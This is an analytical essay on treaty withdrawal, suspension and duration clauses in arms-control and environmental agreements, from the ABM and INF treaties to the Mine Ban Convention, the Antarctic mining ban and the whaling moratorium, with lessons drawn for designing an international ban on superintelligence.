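Putin called the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it (Putin, 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*). He said the decision did not threaten Russia because Russian missiles could penetrate missile defences. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on cutting long-range nuclear weapons. Boese considered this mostly symbolic because START II had never entered into force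 (Boese, 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). Bush and Putin had also just signed a new treaty limiting each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads.

Leaving therefore did little immediate harm, but it may have done more later. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

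### The INF Treaty: leaving in answer to a breach

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The ban had no end date, but the treaty provided for inspections only until 2001.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, later identified as the 9M729. Russia said that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Because inspections had ended years earlier, the treaty offered no reliable way to settle either claim. A permanent ban on superintelligence would need inspections that last as long as the ban.

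In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. NATO's other members supported the finding. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia announced a suspension the same day. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned type.

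The United States used the treaty's exit clause to withdraw, but it cited a separate legal ground, Russia's breach, to justify suspending the treaty immediately. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach is "material" if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured party may then end or suspend it. The International Court of Justice has treated these rules as largely customary law, which also binds the United States.

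Suspension removes most of the protection that a notice period provides, because a state that suspends a treaty over a breach can stop complying much sooner than one that withdraws. The three-month objection period under Article 65 might not prevent this, since a government alarmed about a rival's AI project would surely claim the exception for special urgency.

Article 60 also has a rule for treaties with many parties, which the International Law Commission drafted with disarmament in mind. If one party's material breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them except the violator may suspend the treaty for itself. This rule would almost certainly cover a superintelligence ban, so one state's secret project could give every other party a legal ground to start its own, even if the ban was permanent and had no exit clause. The ban's drafters could prevent this, because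 a treaty's own provisions on breach override Article 60. They could require the other parties to respond together and forbid them to begin the prohibited work, though a frightened government might not obey.

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. It could test one so soon because the treaty had banned production and flight tests but not research, which it had begun in 2017. It first stationed a launcher for such missiles abroad only in 2024, in the Philippines.

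Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned type in any region where the United States had not done so. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. Russia had already fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile at Ukraine. Because the promise was voluntary, Russia could withdraw it without notice or a legal reason.

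### Open Skies: one exit leads to another

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, states in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) that the treaty had 34 parties when the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020.

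The American government complained that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, barred them near part of the Georgian border and refused one over a military exercise in 2019. It also argued that the treaty gave it no intelligence, while Russian flights could help Russia choose civilian targets. The complaints about flights were accusations of breach, but the United States did not have to prove them because it left under the ordinary exit clause. That clause requires the members to hold a conference on the effects of a withdrawal, but does not let them prevent it.

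The American exit took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise that they would not pass their photographs of Russia to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. It complained more that the American departure had made the treaty one-sided than that the other members had broken it. A superintelligence ban could collapse in the same way, but faster, because if either the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to stay.

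### New START: expiry, and what has replaced it

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Its ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021, two weeks after President Joe Biden took office. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and Biden and Putin agreed to use all of it.

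The treaty weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing data in return.

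New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its warhead limits for another year if the United States did too. According to Kommersant, the American government declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reports that on 20 October Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the lack of any treaty framework extremely dangerous and urged talks. He also said Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals.

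As of late November 2026, no treaty had replaced New START. Trump proposed a new agreement when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and has since said that talks with Russia and China are under way (Kommersant). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China sees little reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*).

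### Did unlimited duration make the treaties last longer?

On the bare figures, the treaties of unlimited duration lasted longer than those with fixed terms. The ABM Treaty lasted almost thirty years and the INF Treaty thirty-one. The United States stayed in Open Skies for nearly nineteen years and Russia for nearly twenty. START I and New START, which had fixed terms, each lasted fifteen years.

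One plausible explanation is that a treaty without an end date survives unless a government decides to leave, whereas a treaty with a fixed term lapses unless both governments agree to extend it. If the ABM Treaty had needed renewal after fifteen years, the decision would have fallen in 1987, when President Ronald Reagan was promoting a missile shield that the treaty restricted. An INF Treaty with a twenty-year term would have run out in 2008, soon after Putin had complained that Russia's neighbours were acquiring missiles it was not allowed to have. Either treaty might well have ended at least a decade earlier than it did. New START, which had a fixed term, nearly expired in 2021 and probably survived only because of an American election.

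A fixed term may also encourage a dissatisfied state to wait, as Mill predicted. Neither country formally withdrew from New START, but Russia suspended its participation, which suggests that a state waiting for a treaty to expire does not always comply in the meantime. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, is better evidence for Mill's prediction. Since 1990 it has run in five-year periods that renew automatically unless one side objects, and by 2022 it had outlasted the INF Treaty. But both countries had stopped nuclear testing by 1992, so complying required little of them.

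Four cases are not enough to separate the effect of a duration clause from the effects of other differences between the treaties. The treaties covered different weapons, and negotiators may choose unlimited duration when they already expect an agreement to last. The cases are also not independent, because the same two governments made all four decisions and each exit damaged the relationship that the other treaties depended on. All four treaties failed at least one of the two countries, so a study of every arms treaty the two had signed might reach a different answer. At most, these cases suggest that unlimited duration protects a treaty from neglect and badly timed renewals, although it did not stop a government that had decided to leave.

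### Who may take a state out

The American Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but does not mention ending one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how presidents came to end treaties alone. In the nineteenth century Congress often authorized or instructed the president to give notice, and presidents regularly complied. William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own in 1899. Presidents ending treaties on their own became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and normal over the twentieth century.

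Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress challenged the practice in court after President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on why. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues considered the dispute a political question that courts should leave to the president and Congress. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed. He thought the case had come too early because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. If Congress ever did, he thought, the Court would have a duty to decide. Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision, but only because presidents may choose which foreign governments to recognize, and Carter had just recognized Beijing.

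The judgment left the president free to act but did not establish that he had the right to. When members of the House challenged the ABM withdrawal in *Kucinich v. Bush*, a federal judge relied on *Goldwater* to dismiss that case as well. Howard Wachtel found virtually no controlling precedent on who holds the power to withdraw from treaties.

Open Skies came closer to the conflict Powell had described. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other parties notice of withdrawal. The administration did not wait, and the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that the law was unconstitutional because only the president may execute treaties and conduct diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first time the executive branch had publicly claimed that Congress could not restrict withdrawal at all. Earlier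 administrations had claimed only that the president could act alone if Congress had not forbidden it.

Congress went further in 2023, when it barred the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. This appears to be the first American law to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty. A court might now be more willing to rule on such a dispute, since the Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges may decide whether a statute unlawfully restricts the president. It would be harder to find someone entitled to sue, because a plaintiff must show a personal injury, not just a harm that everyone shares. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty*, by a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, predicts that the office will advise that the president can leave NATO despite the law.

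Russia and China give their legislatures a formal role in leaving treaties. Russian law requires parliament to approve leaving a treaty that it has ratified, and parliament voted for both the Open Skies exit and the New START suspension. Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to end important treaties. Neither body is likely to resist the country's leader, so requiring their approval does little to prevent withdrawal.

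A president could therefore be able to withdraw the United States from a superintelligence ban alone, even if joining it had required the votes of 67 senators. Congress could copy the NATO law, but nobody knows whether such a law would hold up in court. It would be safer to pass an ordinary statute making it a crime to build superintelligence in the United States. A president who left the treaty could not repeal that statute, although he might decline to enforce it.

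A superintelligence treaty could also set a longer notice period. Biden took office about two months after the United States had left Open Skies. If Open Skies had required a year's notice, he could have revoked the withdrawal before it took effect. He had criticized the withdrawal as a candidate, though once in office he decided not to rejoin. A notice period of slightly more than four years would ensure that a presidential election took place before an American withdrawal took effect. But a president who believed that a rival was about to build superintelligence would be unlikely to wait that long, and could try to avoid the delay by alleging a breach.

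## The Mine Ban Convention: withdrawals by states that feel threatened

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 requires each member to give up anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, even if its most likely enemy keeps millions. In the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, by contrast, each country gave something up in return for a promise from the other. No member left the convention for more than 25 years. Then in 2025, five members that border Russia gave notice of withdrawal, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty while it fought Russia.

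### A total ban with no exit in wartime

In the mid-1990s, United Nations talks on landmines produced only modest limits, because they worked by consensus and the heaviest users could block anything stronger. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how a coalition of small and middle powers then worked with campaign groups to write the treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, and it entered into force in March 1999.

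Article 1 commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, make, acquire, store or supply anti-personnel mines. A new member has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear the mines already in its soil. Article 19 forbids reservations, so no state can exempt itself from part of the ban when it joins.

Article 20 gives the treaty unlimited duration and lets any party withdraw. The departing state must explain its reasons in full to the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, but it need not claim that its supreme interests are at stake. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state engaged in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends.

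This last rule follows the law of war. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians, a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until peace. The reasoning is that a government is most tempted to lay mines once fighting has begun, so a ban it could drop then would do little to protect civilians. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States instead asked for a right to withdraw when its supreme interests were threatened, along with an exception for Korea and other changes. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign.

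The wartime rule gives a threatened state a reason to withdraw while it is still at peace. It can also put the victim of an attack at a disadvantage. If Russia had invaded Poland on 19 February 2026, the day before Poland's withdrawal took effect, Poland would have had to fight the whole war without anti-personnel mines, while Russia would have been free to use them.

In a superintelligence ban, the same rule would keep a departing member legally bound if other states bombed its data centres during the notice period. Defenders of the ban might welcome that, but governments would hesitate to join a treaty that stopped them from leaving if they were attacked. The rule would also not delay withdrawal during a tense race between rivals who were not yet fighting, when a government might most want to leave.

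### Five neighbours of Russia leave

Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. Many of these explosives fail to go off on landing and can kill civilians later. The convention has the same wartime rule as the Mine Ban Convention. Lithuania owned no cluster munitions, but its government argued that the country and its allies might need them against a Russian invasion. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and on 6 March 2025 became the first state to leave the convention. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it.

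Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Convention. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend their territory. Finland announced the same intention in April. Each country's parliament approved withdrawal by a large majority.

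| State | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66–14, 16 April | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107–0, 8 May | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81–1, 4 June | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18, 19 June | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413–15 (lower house), 25 June | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

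These votes gave the withdrawals more domestic consent than most treaty exits have, since governments usually withdraw without a vote, but they do not show that the military argument was right. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, who objected that nobody had produced data during the Polish debate showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. Military experts cited in the same article said that a series of defensive belts had slowed the Russians instead.

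Finland and Poland were the last two European Union members to join the convention, both in 2012. Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Although mines are simple weapons, Finland will need about two years after leaving to begin production, which gives other states time to persuade it to reconsider.

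The five states promised to keep observing the law of war, and an older protocol still restricts how they may use mines. But customary international law probably does not forbid them to have mines. A legal commentary reposted as Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* doubts that Finland or Lithuania still has a customary duty not to have them, citing the position of states such as India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea. If a treaty with more than 160 parties has not produced a customary ban in almost thirty years, advocates of a superintelligence ban should not expect customary law to bind states that withdraw from the ban.

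### Ukraine suspends the treaty during a war

Ukraine, a party since 2006, could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. The Express Tribune reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June 2025 while acknowledging the "complexities" of withdrawing in wartime. In July, 299 deputies voted instead to suspend participation until Russia's aggression completely stops, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention*. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine suspends vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) adds that the government introduced, adopted and signed the law within days and without public consultation.

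Ukraine's one-sentence notice of 18 July, which appears in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), announces a suspension "as of July 17" under the Vienna Convention but names no article. The Ukrainian law relies on Article 62, the rule on fundamental changes of circumstances. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), the ministry argued that when Ukraine joined, nobody could have foreseen Russia's invasion and mass use of mines, and that the treaty now gave the aggressor an advantage and restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself.

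The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), by Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, examines the possible legal grounds for the suspension. The convention does not provide for suspension. One could argue that a state with a right to withdraw may take the milder step of suspending, but the suspension would then have to meet the conditions for withdrawal and could not take effect until the war ended.

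The Vienna Convention has several other grounds for suspension, but most of them clearly don't apply to Ukraine's case. The other parties had not consented. Complying with the ban put Ukraine at a disadvantage but was not impossible. Russia's mines did not breach the treaty, because Russia had never joined it.

Kolb thinks that even if Russia had been a party to the Mine Ban Convention, Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention would probably have prevented Ukraine from suspending the treaty over a Russian breach. Under that paragraph, a breach does not justify suspending provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. Drafters of a superintelligence ban might try to get the same protection by presenting the ban as a humanitarian treaty, but a court might not accept that.

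Kolb considers the argument from Article 62 open, though doubtful. Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would not have to fight a non-party that used mines freely. He also notes that Article 62 excludes changes the parties actually foresaw, but may still cover those they merely could have foreseen. Against this, states make treaties on the conduct of war for use in wartime, and the words "never under any circumstances" seem to include an invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, goes further and argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict at all. Article 73 gives this some support, because it leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties.

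The best evidence against Ukraine's position is Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention, which sets a rule for a party that wants to leave during a war, so the drafters had plainly foreseen the situation and decided what should happen. No provision of the Vienna Convention makes such a rule displace Article 62, but the rule makes Article 62's conditions almost impossible to meet.

Ukraine might have had a stronger case if it had relied on self-defence alone, but the Mine Ban Convention would still have been difficult to suspend. The International Law Commission's draft articles of 2011, which are not binding, let a state defending itself suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its right of self-defence. But the Commission's commentary does not extend this to provisions meant to apply in armed conflict, and the draft articles give priority to a treaty's own provisions on war.

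Ukraine also skipped the three-month wait for objections under Article 65 and dated its suspension to the day before its notice. Austria, Belgium and Switzerland formally objected on 17 October 2025 and Norway on 20 October, just under three months after the United Nations circulated the notice. Colombia objected in December. Switzerland condemned Russia's war and use of mines "in the strongest possible terms" but held that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine, and Australia, Britain, France and New Zealand also responded. Most of the 166 states then party to the treaty did not formally object, perhaps because they did not want to criticize a country under invasion.

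The parties discussed the suspension in Geneva in December 2025. After what Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* calls "challenging negotiations", they agreed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *22MSP Final Report* (2025) treats Ukraine as still a party, calls on it to engage further and invites it to a "cooperative dialogue". It also names Ukraine and Greece as failing to comply with the duty to destroy stockpiles, but its passage on the suspension threatens no penalty. The report does not list Ukraine as a participant. The parties' finding on suspension still stood when they opened their next annual meeting on 30 November 2026.

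The finding did not change Ukraine's conduct. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including types that drones can drop. Ukraine had begun to depart from the treaty before the suspension, when the United States sent it mines in 2024. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* calls the country's violations the most serious in the treaty's history, though it adds that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale.

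The wartime rule therefore failed to restrain the one party that openly challenged it, though it may have affected the form of Ukraine's decision. Ukraine suspended the convention until the end of the war and remains a party, and the 2025 meeting welcomed its updated plan for clearing mined land. When the fighting ends, Ukraine will not need to rejoin, and the other parties can immediately insist that it comply with the ban. This helps with mines, because people can dig them up again. It would help much less if a government had used a wartime suspension to build superintelligence.

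Responsible Statecraft argues that Ukraine's suspension threatens the treaty far more than the five withdrawals, which were at least lawful. That seems right as a matter of precedent, because if Ukraine's claim succeeded, any party could wait until it was at war and then stop complying immediately, without needing the exit clause.

### The stricter clause in the nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons for all its parties and has a similar wartime rule. Under Article 17, a state may withdraw only if it meets the same supreme-interests test as in the NPT, and it must give twelve months' notice. If the state is party to an armed conflict when the twelve months end, it remains bound until it is no longer party to one.

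The two conditions conflict, because an invasion would be the most obvious extraordinary event but would also stop the withdrawal from taking effect. The clause mainly helps a state that expects a war more than a year ahead and says so publicly.

No party has tested this wartime rule. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the treaty has 75 parties and that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended in December 2026. None of the parties has nuclear weapons, so a party that was attacked would need years to build any, and the war might be over before the rule made a difference. Such a rule would matter more in a treaty whose members could build the banned technology within months.

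### Did the stigma fail?

Campaigners for the mine ban hoped it would make mines shameful even for governments that did not join. For a long time this seemed to work on the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States refused to join because it thought mines were still needed in Korea. Yet it produced no new ones, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. In 2025, the Trump administration reversed the earlier limits on use.

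The withdrawals suggest that the stigma against mines lasted only while they seemed unnecessary. Poland and Finland had destroyed their stocks when a Russian attack looked unlikely. Once an attack looked possible, nearly all their legislators voted to leave the convention so that their countries could have mines again.

Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, answers that the withdrawals "do not define the treaty". The membership figures support her. By November 2026 the treaty had 162 parties. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon had joined while the five were leaving, Lebanon during a conflict on its own territory. Of the 162 parties, 157 report having no stockpiled mines, and members have destroyed more than 55 million.

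But most of those parties face no likely invader, so their staying is weak evidence of how a threatened state behaves. Six NATO members share a land border with Russia, and all six belonged to the treaty at the start of 2025. Five have since left. Norway stayed and also objected to Ukraine's suspension. These six are a better guide to how states would treat a superintelligence ban, because any state able to build the technology would have reason to fear that a rival might build it first.

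The way the five left is more encouraging. They gave public notice, stated their reasons and waited six months, even though they believed their security was at stake. The other parties had time to argue with them, and at the December 2025 meeting those parties recorded regret but accepted that the five were exercising a right. The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly violated the biological weapons ban without ever giving notice that it was leaving. An exit clause can evidently lead law-abiding governments to announce what they intend to do. In this case the announcement changed nobody's decision, and if a state announced that it was leaving a superintelligence ban, its rivals might start building too.

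### A ban without the leading military powers

Thirty-five states remain outside the Mine Ban Convention, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. The treaty has still done much good, because each country that gives up mines spares some people from injury whatever other countries do. In 2025, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, about half of them in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined. Both countries have also had long wars, so the treaty is not the only reason figures are lower elsewhere.

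A superintelligence ban would not benefit countries one by one in this way. If the fears behind it are justified, 162 states could comply fully and still be in danger from one that had not joined.

The absence of the leading powers also weakened the mine ban among its own members. Russia's neighbours left, and Ukraine suspended the convention, because Russia remained free to use mines. Kolb wonders whether the rule against leaving in wartime will now discourage other states from joining humanitarian treaties, for fear of fighting an enemy that has not accepted the same limits. A superintelligence ban without the United States or China would give every member capable of building superintelligence a similar grievance from the start.

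Axworthy's method produced a strict text quickly because governments that wanted exceptions could not block it. Supporters of a superintelligence ban could use the same method, and the resulting stigma might slow countries that did not join for some years, as it apparently slowed the United States on mines. But to bind the United States and China, they would have to negotiate with both, and the American requests at Oslo suggest that one of a great power's first demands would be a right to leave in an emergency.

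## The Antarctic mining ban: no end date and a guarded way to change it

The United States also demanded a way out of the 1991 ban on mining in Antarctica. It got one, but no state can use it before 2053, and then only if most of the countries that govern the continent have already voted to allow mining. The ban has no end date and is so hard to change that it could last indefinitely, even though no one called it perpetual.

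### Why states abandoned the minerals convention

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and froze seven countries' territorial claims without settling them. The twelve original signatories and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, known as the consultative parties, make decisions under the treaty. The treaty has no rule on minerals, so the consultative parties spent most of the 1980s negotiating one. In June 1988, in Wellington, they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict environmental conditions.

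The consultative parties had political reasons to finish the minerals agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the American Congress, explained in *Polar Prospects* (1989) that the parties wanted to keep Antarctica off the agenda of the United Nations, where interest in it was growing. From 1991 any of them could also call a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty, and they hoped to have the agreement in place by then.

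On 22 May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign the convention and would seek a complete ban on mining. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in August. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* says they argued that mining was incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment. Anderson's *Antarctic Treaty Talks Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining* reports that environmental groups, which had pressed for a ban, feared that any mechanism for permitting mining, however rigorous, would lead to mining. The convention could not enter into force without the agreement of every state that claimed territory in Antarctica, so either country's refusal was enough to stop it.

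The environmentalists' fear also applies to a conditional ban on superintelligence. An agency that decided when such a system was safe enough to build would face constant pressure to approve one, and a plain ban creates no such agency.

States negotiated the replacement in just under a year and adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited" (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991). Article 24 forbids reservations. The Protocol needed ratification by all 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991, and it entered into force on 14 January 1998. Since then, a country has had to ratify the Protocol before becoming a consultative party, so it cannot get a vote on Antarctica without accepting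 the ban.

### How Article 25 works

Article 25 provides two ways to change the Protocol. The first can be used at any time and follows the amendment procedure of the Antarctic Treaty, which requires all the consultative parties to agree to the change and ratify it.

The second way becomes available in January 2048, when the Protocol will have been in force for 50 years. If any consultative party then requests a conference to review the Protocol, the parties must hold one. To adopt a change, the conference needs a majority of all the parties to the Protocol, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change enters into force when three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all of the 1991 group.

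Paragraph 5 adds that the ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what terms. The regime must also protect the position of every state on the territorial claims. Any proposal to a review conference to change Article 7 must include such a regime, so the conference cannot simply repeal the ban. States would have to negotiate a mining regime, as they did in the 1980s, and get Australia and France to ratify it, which did not happen then. The mining ban is therefore closer to a conditional prohibition than a permanent one, although any of 26 countries can refuse the agreement needed to lift it.

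The same paragraph contains the exit clause. If a conference adopts a change to the mining ban and the change has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. Its withdrawal takes effect two years later.

Suppose a consultative party requests a conference in 2048 and the Protocol's membership is the same as in 2016. In 2016 the Protocol had 38 parties, 29 of them consultative, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016).

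| Step | Who must agree | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by unanimity, at any time | All 29 consultative parties | Any one of the 29 |
| Calling a review conference, from 2048 | One consultative party | Nobody |
| Adopting a change at the conference | 20 of the 38 parties, including 20 of the 26 from 1991 | Any seven of the 26, or any 19 of the 38 |
| Bringing the change into force | All 26 from 1991, who already make up more than three quarters of the 29 consultative parties | Any one of the 26 |
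| Leaving, if the change is not in force after three years | Only the departing state | Nobody |

Three quarters of 26 is 19.5, so at least 20 of the 1991 group must vote for a change. Those 20 would also be a majority of the 38 parties, which means the original group could adopt a change without anyone else's support. The Protocol counts all parties, not only those that vote, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which became consultative parties after 1991, can block an amendment that requires unanimity but not one made through a review conference. The 26 original states could meet the three-quarters rule for ratification by themselves as long as there were no more than 34 consultative parties.

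A country that wants to mine therefore cannot leave by itself. Twenty of the 1991 group must first vote for a mining regime, and at least one of them must then fail to ratify it for three years. The exit clause would put heavy pressure on a country that refused to ratify, because it would have to weigh regulated mining against the risk that others would leave the Protocol and mine without any of its environmental rules.

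The Protocol has no other withdrawal clause. A party that tried to leave earlier would have to rely on Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, and the other parties could argue that because the drafters included only a narrow right to withdraw, they must have meant to exclude a broader one.

### Why the United States wanted a way out

The draft that negotiators agreed in April 1991 had no exit clause of this kind. Even after 50 years, the consultative parties could lift the ban only if they all agreed, so a single country could have kept it in place forever. The American government refused to accept this, and the June session in Madrid ended without adopting the Protocol.

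In a floor statement kept by Vote Smart, a senator who opposed the Bush administration's policy said that American delegates had gone to Madrid with instructions to seek a temporary ban of perhaps 20 or 30 years. The senator said Congress had called for an indefinite ban in 1990.

Hawke wrote to President George H. W. Bush after the June session failed, and Japan and the Soviet Union reportedly wrote to him too. On 3 July Bush announced that the United States would sign. He explained in his statement that the new proposal for lifting or amending the ban protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

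Bush's argument resembles Jefferson's objection to binding the living, but the clause only partly answers it. The clause lets a later generation escape if one government blocks a change that most others support. A later generation in a single country can't use it unless 20 governments already agree. It also doesn't help people who would rather inherit an unmined continent, since one country's departure could deprive them of that.

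### What happens in 2048

The mining ban has no end date, but many people believe it expires in 2048. The mistake dates back to the Protocol's signing. The next day, the Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991) carried a Reuters report that the accord banned mining "for the next 50 years". The same report quoted the chairman of the meeting, Carlos Blasco, calling the prohibition "virtually impossible to reverse after that".

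The ban will continue after 2048 unless a consultative party asks for a conference and all 26 original states ratify a replacement. In 2016 all 29 consultative parties backed a US-initiated resolution declaring their firm commitment to keeping the ban, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctica* (2016). In 2023 they again warned against the myth that the ban expires in 2048, in a non-binding declaration adopted in Helsinki, according to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*.

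The date still matters because it opens the only lawful way out, but nothing may happen when it arrives. Any consultative party has been able to call for a review of the Antarctic Treaty itself since 1991, and none has.

The myth persists because people easily mistake a review date for an expiry date. With a technology ban, that mistake could do damage if companies or governments began preparing for the day they expected the ban to end. Drafters could reduce the risk by stating, next to the review date, that the ban continues if the review produces no agreement.

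### The whaling moratorium: a temporary ban that nobody could lift

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits in an annex to its 1946 founding convention. Article III of the convention, printed in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), requires three quarters of the members voting to approve any change to the annex. In 1982 the commission set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season, by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions, which was one more vote in favour than it needed.

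The new paragraph, 10(e), also required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider setting other limits. In *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, Morishita (2013) collects statements from the time to show that the moratorium's supporters presented it as temporary. Britain said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain called the measure a temporary interruption. Morishita worked for a Japanese fisheries institute and defends whaling, but the wording of 10(e) supports him on this point.

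The whaling moratorium has lasted because the paragraph that created it has no end date. It set the limits at zero for 1986 "and thereafter". The commission had to consider a change by 1990 but did not have to make one, and any new limit needed three quarters of the votes, which neither side has had since. If the zero limits had expired in 1990 unless three quarters of the members renewed them, the same voting rule would have favoured the whalers.

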